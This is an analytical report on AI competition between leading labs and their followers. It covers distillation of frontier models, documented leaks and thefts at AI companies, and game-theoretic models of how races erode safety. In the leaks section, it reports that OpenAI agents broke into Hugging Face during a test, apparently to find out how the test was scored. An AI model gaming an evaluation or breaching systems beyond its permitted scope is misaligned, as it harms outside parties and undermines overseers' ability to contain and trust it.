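Epoch AI looked at distilled copies of DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and a copy with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Overall, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold.

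We can use the cost formula from the discussion of followers to convert that guess into a waiting time. If distillation cuts computing needs to a third, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would wait about 13 months instead of 25 when costs fall threefold a year, and about 5 months instead of 10 when they fall sixteenfold. This would explain much of why followers stay only a few months behind. But the calculation may count some progress twice, because the estimates of falling costs might already include gains from distillation.

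#### How much followers depend on it

American security agencies think Chinese companies depend on distillation to stay competitive. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of distilling American models and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly argues that firms in such a competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they spent so much on something that didn't help them. That seems right, but distillation could be worth the money without being essential.

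The agencies' details also have problems. They write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models. They also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thinks that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

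Lambert accepts that distillation helps, especially when a company moves into a new subject and needs good examples to start from. He thinks it is becoming less important because developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns from its own successes. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further, arguing that cutting Chinese labs off from American models would do them little harm. Distilled text gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, but DeepSeek showed in its original R1 paper that a model could learn to reason without distilled text, though less efficiently. Zyphra itself distils from other companies' models, so the author has first-hand knowledge of the practice and some reason to defend it.

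The effect of ending distillation depends largely on whether followers could replace the text they now take. American labs pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. The equivalent Chinese industry is small, which CNAS treats as a sign that Chinese companies rely on distillation. The Zyphra researcher thinks that they distil because it is much cheaper, and that China has enough experts to build such an industry quickly. If so, ending distillation would raise followers' costs and slow them for a while, but would not stop them.

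Nobody has measured the effect directly. CNAS explains that doing so would mean training the same model twice, with and without the distilled text, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that no outside analyst has. Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles, but that might be because science and coding skills are easier to distil or because Chinese companies care more about them.

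Better evidence may come soon. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. If distillation really is the core of Chinese development and other companies achieve similar cuts, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind over the next year or so. This will be a rough test, because the estimate is Anthropic's own and rests on early evidence, and because followers also buy logs of other people's conversations with the models, as Tom's Hardware notes. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) also reports that security researchers found a way to move reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before it answers) between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

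#### What happens to the safeguards

Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because the follower chooses which answers to collect and has no need to collect refusals. Any filters around the original model also stay with its developer. The follower could add its own protections, so weak safeguards in a distilled model are partly the follower's choice. Several Chinese open-weight models have weak safeguards, but nobody has shown that distillation is the reason.

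A developer can close fraudulent accounts, but it can't recover text that a follower has already used for training. The capability can then spread to other developers. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has it, others can freely distil from that developer's models. Tom's Hardware cites a claim that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data.

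### How far skill and computing power limit a thief

A leak is often worth less than it seems. Much of what a leading lab knows is tacit, meaning its staff can do it but have never written it down. A follower with plenty of good text may still not know how to use it. Interconnects reports many cases in which training on a particular model's outputs unexpectedly made the trained model worse. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and Lambert describes the first round of training on its answers as the start of a long and strenuous process. A company also has to build its own varied practice tasks that a model can't cheat on and reliable ways to score its attempts, which are the usual bottlenecks according to *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*.

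Computing power limits a thief too. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating the model's own attempts. Anthropic says that even large-scale distillation needs advanced chips.

Tests of finished models give this view some support. The White House said in April 2026 that models made by unauthorised distillation do not match the original's full performance, though they may seem to on some benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes tests by AISI and CAISI in which the leading American models built complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 built none.

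The gap may not last, however. Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the White House statement was true a few months earlier but no longer always holds. The newer GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, according to American government testers cited by Anthropic. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic also claims Zhipu AI developed the model with cyber skills extracted from American models.

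Distillation also partly makes up for a follower's shortage of chips, because the stronger model runs on the leader's hardware. According to Interconnects, distillation is a shortcut to more computing, and getting access to a forbidden model is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

*Kimi K3 Distillation Claim Exposes U.S. Politicians' AI Blind Spot* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that distillation alone could never have produced a model as good as Kimi K3. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. If they are right, stopping distillation would lengthen the leader's lead less than American officials hope. But a lab that can build Kimi K3 largely on its own could also make very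 good use of a stolen recipe.

Tacit skill therefore protects a leading team's methods much better from amateurs than from its closest rivals. It protects weights far less, because running a finished model is much easier than making one. A small group with stolen weights and one server would still lack the computing power to run thousands of copies or train a successor. Whether that keeps people safe depends on how much harm a single uncontained copy can do and whether it can get more hardware.

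## Leaks and thefts at AI companies

Most of what has leaked from AI companies is code, documents and conversations rather than model weights. Some of it leaked by accident, and some through outside intruders, employees, or suppliers, customers and other partners. The evidence varies in quality. In some cases the company has admitted the loss or a jury has convicted the thief, while others rest on untested charges or on claims by hackers with something to sell.

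### Accidents

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant. Companies usually scramble the code of such agent software before distributing it, so that customers can run it but not easily read it. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) traces the leak to an internal debugging file that Anthropic had bundled into a routine update. The file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, and a security researcher, Chaofan Shou, quickly noticed it. Fortune (2026) reported that the archive contained about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files.

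A spokesperson for Anthropic confirmed that the release had included "some internal source code" and blamed human error in packaging rather than a security breach. The company said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Published descriptions of the files mention only code, and the files are too small to contain the weights of a large model. At 40 characters a line, half a million lines take up about 20 megabytes, while a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, 50,000 times as much.

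Copies of the code spread faster than Anthropic could remove them. Quartz reported that a post linking to the code had more than 21 million views within hours. Anthropic took the package down from the public registry where developers download it and from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. By then people had made over 40,000 copies on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

Anthropic then sent more than 8,000 copyright takedown requests, according to Claw Times, a website that relays reports from The Guardian and the South China Morning Post. Someone had also written a new version of the program, which reportedly became the fastest-downloaded project in GitHub's history. Copyright protects a program's text but not its ideas, so a thorough rewrite can still spread the design after every direct copy has been removed.

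Competitors could study how Anthropic had built one of its main products and read about unreleased features such as Kairos and autoDream. Claw Times adds that developers in China, where people can't use Anthropic's services, hurried to download the code. It is unclear how much the code helped any of them, since they still needed a model to run it with.

Fortune had reported another accident at Anthropic days earlier. The company had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about a powerful new model that it called Mythos or Capybara internally. In the draft, Anthropic described the model's cybersecurity risks as unprecedented. Competitors could not run the model from the draft, but they now knew that Anthropic had a system it considered dangerously good at hacking, and Anthropic could hardly take that information back.

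### Outside intruders

In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model, according to a Reuters investigation in The Indian Express. OpenAI says the hacker got into only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. But five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that it had kept much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, though it has since restricted access to sensitive work.

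The public first learned of the intrusion in July 2024, when The New York Times reported it. OpenAI's executives had told employees in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. They may have been right, but nobody outside the company could check at the time. No effect on a competitor has come to light.

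In the summer of 2026, three researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's internal code with Claude's help. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that they took over an employee's account to see how far a security flaw went, which gave them access to OpenAI's private code on GitHub. OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours of hearing from them. Deutscher dates the episode to 24 June, while Reuters puts it in July. July is almost certainly right, because the researchers used Claude Opus 5 on the day it was released, 24 July.

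People who spoke to The Wall Street Journal said the code included OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". OpenAI says its main repository does not hold all of its code, and does not hold its models' weights or critical details. It says much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls. Both accounts could be partly true. Reuters' sources say OpenAI stored most of its code in one place, where anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones they didn't work on. A thief with one employee's account could have learned far more than that employee needed to know. The code's size and complexity may have put off some thieves in the past, but AI agents can now search it for them.

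OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely. The researchers reported what they found, so the code probably went no further. But the weaknesses existed before Hacktron found them, so someone malicious could have exploited them earlier.

Stolen code can also resurface long after the theft. Code from Mistral AI leaked in May 2026, and in September somebody offered Mistral code for sale. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that the company denied being hacked again and that the code on sale closely resembled the code from May. If Mistral is right, there was only one theft, but four months later the company still had no control over the stolen code. Anyone who bought the code would have good reason to keep quiet about it, so any benefit to a competitor would be hard to detect.

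In another case, AI agents from OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers, during a test in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported in August that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored, so this was not an attempt to pass secrets to a competitor. But OpenAI's failure to contain its agents still led to a security breach at another company. Three people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that it had not regularly checked the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes (isolated environments) where researchers test new models. OpenAI says it now does.

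### Insiders

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, an engineer who joined Google in 2019 and wrote software for its supercomputing data centres. He copied confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and at trial they presented over 2,000 pages.

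The files described Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Descriptions of the case don't mention model weights or the recipe for a particular model. A competitor could have used the material to build better computing systems, but would still have needed the money and hardware.

While working for Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup, Rongshu, and then founded another, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he circulated a document in November 2023 in which Zhisuan proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform.

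Google confronted Ding only in December 2023, more than a year and a half after the first upload and seven months after the last. He told an internal investigator that he had uploaded files as evidence of his work and did not plan to leave, according to court documents cited in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. Soon after, he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had presented his company to investors in China. The FBI searched his home and cloud account, then arrested him in March 2024.

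In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*). Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

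Chhabria described the theft in that ruling as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google's losses of over $189,000. Mint reports an additional fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500.

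The theft is therefore proven, but there is no proof that the Chinese government played a role or that a competitor benefited. Ding's lawyers say Zhisuan no longer operates. This suggests the stolen designs were not enough to build a successful company, although his arrest gave him little time to try.

A more recent case against an employee has not reached trial. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room, where staff discussed sensitive research, new products and dealings with government agencies. Agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, prosecutors say that cameras recorded him checking the spot where the device had been, in a room he was not allowed to enter, and that security staff found a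 similar device in his bag.

ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes that the complaint does not accuse him of spying. The authorities have not publicly shown that anyone received a recording or that the Saudi government was involved.

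Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI project, and that they may bring more serious charges. They have left open whether he hoped to help a foreign government, his own business prospects or both. A judge refused him bail on 19 October because he might flee. According to *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026), he was free on bond by 25 November and his lawyer was looking forward to defending the case.

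If the allegations are true, the recorder could capture knowledge that staff discuss but may never write down. Prosecutors think it had been in the room for only about two days when OpenAI found it. Its contents were encrypted, and finding the device does not by itself show whether it had already transmitted anything.

### Suppliers, customers and other partners

A company that guards its own systems well can still be exposed through other suppliers' software. In autumn 2026 researchers from Cathedral, an American security startup, tried for several days to break into Anthropic directly and failed. They then deployed AI agents, which found a way in through other suppliers' business software in less than 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Cathedral was taking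 part in Anthropic's programme that pays outsiders to find weaknesses, and it reported its findings to the company in early October.

Cathedral says the messages included discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic says the breach covered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, and that Cathedral did not reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. The breach exposed contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. Both accounts can be true, because employees can discuss important research in a messaging system that contains no code.

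Anthropic detected some of the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral reported it, and cut off access the same day, according to Inc. Russia, citing The Washington Post. Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had exploited the same weaknesses. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral says it kept its data access to a minimum.

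Neither company is neutral, since Cathedral sells security services to the US government and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, head of information security at another AI company, Cognition, examined the findings and considered them serious. He thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software suppliers better.

In April, Bloomberg had already reported that unauthorised users had gained access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor. A few weeks earlier, outsiders had learned about Mythos from the draft blog post. A developer can cut off unauthorised users, but they keep any answers they have collected.

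Partners have also leaked weights. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone who presumably had access through this program posted them for anyone to download. Meta sent takedown requests, but too many people already had copies, and hobbyists soon ran the smaller versions on laptops. In July 2023 Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2.

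In January 2024, a compressed copy of one of Mistral's models appeared online. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described it as an old model.

Neither company lost the best model in the world, and both had already shared the files with outsiders.

### Whether anyone has stolen a leading model's weights

No company appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's full weights. Such a theft may still have happened, because the companies' defences are not strong enough to make it implausible.

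In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below the third of five security levels on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, a Greek account of the story, explains that a company at that level can repel ordinary attacks but remains exposed to spying by the most capable states. The Financial Times's two sources described a vulnerability, not a theft. Anthropic accepted that it needed to invest more in defending against state attackers, while OpenAI said it had many layers of protection.

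A capable thief might also leave little evidence. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that attacks on AI systems may produce no reliable forensic records. For example, an attacker can approximate a model by sending it many queries, which uses the service as its developer intended. The warning applies less to theft of the weights themselves, because the thief has to move a very large file and the company may notice.

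Even when a company knows about a breach, the public may not hear about it for a long time.

| Case | When it began | When the company knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding's theft from Google | May 2022 | December 2023 | March 2024 |
| Hacker in OpenAI's Slack | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | July 2024 |
| Claude Code leak | 30 or 31 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 | 31 March 2026 |
| Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code | July 2026 | July 2026 | September 2026 |
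| Recorder at OpenAI | About 28 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 |
| Cathedral's access to Anthropic | By early October 2026 | Early October 2026 | Late October 2026 |

Some of these delays have good explanations. A company needs time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, and police may want to watch a suspect before arresting him. These reasons don't as easily explain the 15 months between OpenAI telling its staff about the 2023 intrusion and the newspaper report.

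Outsiders revealed most of these cases. Shou found the Claude Code files, prosecutors announced the charges against Ding and Alfozan, journalists uncovered the 2023 intrusion, and the researchers at Hacktron and Cathedral had an interest in publicising their own success. A theft that leads to no arrest and that nobody wants credit for may never become public. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent accidents, friendly hackers and clumsy thieves relative to operations by skilled intelligence services.

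This is a problem for any plan that depends on a lead. Google took more than a year and a half to confront Ding, far longer than recent leads have lasted. A leader that is equally slow to discover a theft could keep planning around a lead it no longer has.

### Which routes recur and what companies recover

Every route has produced more than one known case, so closing just one won't make a company safe. OpenAI has had trouble with outside intruders and, if the charges are true, with an employee. Anthropic has twice published material by accident, and outsiders have twice got in through its suppliers. Companies can also distil a competitor's models without breaking in.

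Intruders have repeatedly reached messages and internal documents. The 2023 hacker and Cathedral's agents both got into Slack, and Hacktron's researchers got into a code repository that much of OpenAI's staff could read. A leading team is more likely to lose its methods than its weights. Few people need to handle the weights, so a company can keep them on a few heavily guarded machines, but guarding everything its researchers write to each other that closely would slow down their work.

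Companies have recovered very little of this material. They have done best when one identifiable person had it, as when OpenAI found the recorder or the FBI searched Ding's home and account. Even then, it is difficult to prove that no other copies exist. Once strangers had the files, as with Claude Code, LLaMA and Mistral's code, the companies could at most remove some copies. The courts have been too slow to protect a company's lead. Chhabria sentenced Ding more than four years after his first upload, and by then competitors had surpassed the models Google was training when he began.

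## How a race lowers the winner's safety

A follower might build or obtain an AI and fail to contain it. A follower can also make the leader's AI more dangerous, even without ever finishing its own, because a leader that would otherwise be careful may cut its precautions to stay ahead of a close rival.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a well-known model of this effect, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed.

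### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It also chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

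A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 5, the best possible team's lead over the worst is five times the most any team could gain by dropping precautions. If μ is 0.5, the worst possible team could beat the best by taking no precautions while the best took all of them.

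### How much safety the leader gives up

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing safety below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the gap by skipping precautions. By going just below that level, the follower wins with an AI that is safe with probability of almost *s* − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore stays behind as long as:

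*s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s*

This simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses:

*s = min(1, Δ/e)*

With Δ = 0.3 and *e* = 1, for example, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5 instead, the follower could win with a safety of just under 0.2, and it would do so because at *e* = 1 it gets nothing from the leader's victory. The follower never builds an AI in this equilibrium, but its ability to build one is enough to make the leader less safe.

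If full precautions would slow a team by two years and the leader is six months ahead, which is roughly the recent lead over open-weight models, Δ is 0.25. The chance of disaster is then 75% when *e* = 1, 50% when *e* = 0.5, and zero when *e* is 0.25 or less.

Before the race, nobody knows how large the gap will be, and small gaps are more likely than large ones. With two teams, a gap of Δ has probability density 2(μ − Δ)/μ². For *e* ≤ μ, the average chance of disaster is therefore:

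*∫₀ᵉ (1 − Δ/e) × 2(μ − Δ)/μ² dΔ = e/μ − e²/(3μ²)*

Armstrong and colleagues give a formula for any number of teams, which reduces to the same expression for two. With *e* = 1, the average risk is 67% for μ = 1, 42% for μ = 2 and 19% for μ = 5. As μ approaches zero, so that capability hardly matters, disaster becomes almost certain. Lower enmity always reduces the risk, but even when teams barely mind losing (*e* = 0.1), the average risk is still about 10% for μ = 1.

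### Adding a leak

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss leaks, so the following calculation is an extension of their model rather than one of their results. A leak that helps the follower makes Δ smaller. If it halves the gap from 0.6 to 0.3, the chance of disaster changes as follows:

| Enmity | Before the leak (Δ = 0.6) | After the leak (Δ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1 | 40% | 70% |
| *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 40% |

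If full precautions take two years, the leak shrinks the leader's lead from about 14 months to about seven. With moderate enmity, the leader could be completely safe before the leak but not after it. The leak does this harm even though the follower never trains or runs anything, so the leader would be no safer if it knew that the follower had excellent containment.

If a leak left the teams exactly level, the leader would cut its safety to zero at any positive level of enmity. Two identical shops in a price war face the same incentive, because each can win every customer by charging slightly less than the other. This result is too extreme to take literally, because real teams never know that they are exactly level, but it suggests that the last few months of a lead are the most valuable.

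The leader might not know about the leak, as Google did not know about Ding's copying for more than a year. At *e* = 0.5, an unaware leader would keep its safety at 1. The follower, now only 0.3 behind, could win with safety of just under 0.7, and would prefer that to the 0.5 it would get if the leader won. The chance of disaster would be 30%, ten percentage points lower than if the leader had known and responded. At *e* = 1, the chance would be 70% whether or not the leader knew. So in this model, discovering a leak can make the outcome more dangerous, although a real leader would also use the discovery to prevent the next leak.

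### Why knowing more can make the race worse

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's, as in the calculations above. The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams with *e* = 1, using the formulas in their paper.

| μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows both |
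|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 19% |

If the teams have no information, they all choose the same safety level *s*. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more than a rival winning. The cut also lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*, because the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning and would now win with a less safe AI. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if it is above 1.

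A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, while weak teams take risks. A reckless team therefore wins only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the follower is close behind, even if both are very capable. A close race between two strong teams is much more likely than every team being weak, so the risk falls more slowly as μ grows.

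In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. But knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With enmity *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% if every team knows all capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own. When enmity is low, a leader cuts fewer corners on safety if it can see that it is comfortably ahead.

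In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the case of total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies now compare their models on public benchmarks every few weeks, so the field no longer seems close to that case. If the race model is right, the field has lost an unintended source of safety.

### More teams

When everybody knows everything, adding teams always increases the risk, because the best two of five teams tend to be closer together than two teams on their own. With *e* = 1 and μ = 5, the risk rises from 19% with two teams to 39% with five. The risk also rises when nobody knows anything, for example from zero to 60% with μ = 2.

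If teams know only their own capabilities, the effect of adding teams depends on μ. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44%. With μ = 5, the same increase lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to skimp on safety. Armstrong and colleagues give this exception little weight. They recommend encouraging groups to merge, and note that splitting a team up would help only if the new teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other.

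*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which presents a more recent economic model, also finds that market size matters. Above a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, presumably because a rival would otherwise get there first. In the model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

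### What the model leaves out

In the model, the race ends when one team finishes, so if that team's AI is safe, nobody has to worry about the AI that another team finishes six months later. The model therefore overstates how much containment helps, because a contained AI may do nothing to stop the next team.

Everyone in the model also knows exactly how dangerous each choice is. Real teams disagree about this, and the winner might be the team that most underestimates the danger. The model assumes that each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. Some precautions probably slow a team very little, and some may make a product more reliable and easier to sell. Better safety research could also reduce the slowdown over time.

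Competition might even slow some companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make companies deploy AI too early, but that they may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, nobody gains by waiting. That assumption is reasonable if the first AI determines the whole outcome, because a follower would have no time to use what it learned.

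The model's most important omission may be time. Each team makes a single choice, so it can't slow down to see whether its rival does the same, or speed up to punish a rival that doesn't. Armstrong and colleagues list adding time as a possible refinement, along with vaguer information about capabilities and levels of enmity that vary between teams. They also assume that teams calculate and make their best choice, while *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests how people actually behave.

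### Companies that can respond to each other

The economists Fudenberg and Koh have since modelled a race in which two companies watch each other (*Racing to Ruin*, 2026). In their model, each company develops a technology at the same constant speed until it decides to stop, and it cannot start again. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The more advanced of the two technologies determines the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The risk comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it disappears once both have stopped.

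Suppose first that each company sees immediately when the other stops. A company that keeps going while its rival stands still raises its profits at some rate, say 50% a year. It wants to continue while the yearly risk of disaster is below that rate and to stop once the risk is above it. When the risk reaches this level, either company can stop without falling behind, because it knows the other will see it stop and have no reason to go on alone. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in every equilibrium both companies have stopped by then.

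They may still stop very late. In the simplest version of the model, a company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β, and the risk starts at λ₀ and grows at rate κ. Both companies stop after:

*τ = (1/κ) × ln(α/λ₀)*

In an illustrative case with α = 50% a year, β = 25%, an initial risk of 5% a year and κ = 50%, the companies race for about 4.6 years, and the chance of disaster before they stop is 59%. If they could commit to stopping on the same day, they would stop when the risk reached α − β, or 25% a year. That would happen after about 3.2 years, with a 33% chance of disaster by then. Rivalry therefore adds 26 percentage points to the chance of disaster, even with perfect information. The 33% is also high, because the companies count only their own profits and ignore what a disaster would do to everyone else.

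This conclusion also depends on the danger ending when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if an advanced system remains dangerous for as long as it exists, which seems a better description of a contained AI that might escape. In that case, stopping avoids only the risk that further development would add. A severe but constant danger no longer stops the race, and raising the danger by the same amount at every stage makes the race longer, because companies that already expect to lose everything have little reason to be careful.

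### Trust and the speed of news

A company might take some time to notice that a rival has stopped. Until then, the company that stopped first falls behind and still faces the risk that its rival creates. Fudenberg and Koh show that if companies learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain.

How slow news must be to keep companies racing depends on the model's parameters. In the main example, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the risk is constant at 1, and companies discount future profits at a rate of 0.1. If these are rates per year, disaster comes after one year of racing on average, and racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. A shorter delay would not by itself prevent these two companies from stopping, because racing is so dangerous and stopping is so valuable.

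Distrust is harder to overcome. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each company might be a type that never stops racing, whatever its rival does. If each company doubts the other enough, both race forever in every equilibrium. When trust is moderate, they may stop together at once or race forever. When it is high, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever.

Faster news about a rival can make companies less likely to stop when trust is at intermediate levels. Companies can stop together on an agreed date, but each is tempted to continue until it has confirmed that the other stopped. When news is fast, waiting for confirmation has little downside, so both wait and neither stops. If news is faster still, one company can stop first without losing much, because a rational rival will soon see this and follow.

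Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where each company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news takes longer than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, the companies can still stop together. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

This example is a little artificial, because when companies are that likely to be irrational, at least one of them will almost certainly race forever. Suppose instead that each company has a 50% chance of being rational and news takes two years. By the paper's formula, the probability that two rational companies race forever is at most about 4%. But both companies are rational only a quarter of the time, so the chance of disaster is still at least 75%. This is again the problem of the least careful team, since a rational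 company can do nothing about a rival that never stops.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, concludes from the paper that slowing AI development would require both openness from companies about their progress and tools for checking what they report. His conclusion fits the cases where trust is high or checks are very fast. But in the intermediate cases, moderately fast checks could be worse than slow ones.

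### Slowing down instead of stopping

In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption that companies can never resume after stopping. Each company can choose any speed from zero to full speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a constant rate *g*, which is slower than full speed. There is no risk while the more capable company's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, the risk either stays constant or grows as the AI gets further ahead of safety research.

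The companies can either race or pace themselves, which means advancing only as fast as safety research does. Let λ stand for the constant yearly risk that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual, changing risk. The possible outcomes are:

| Risk | What the companies can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| λ < (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Race, but not pace themselves forever |
| Between the two limits | Either race or pace themselves |
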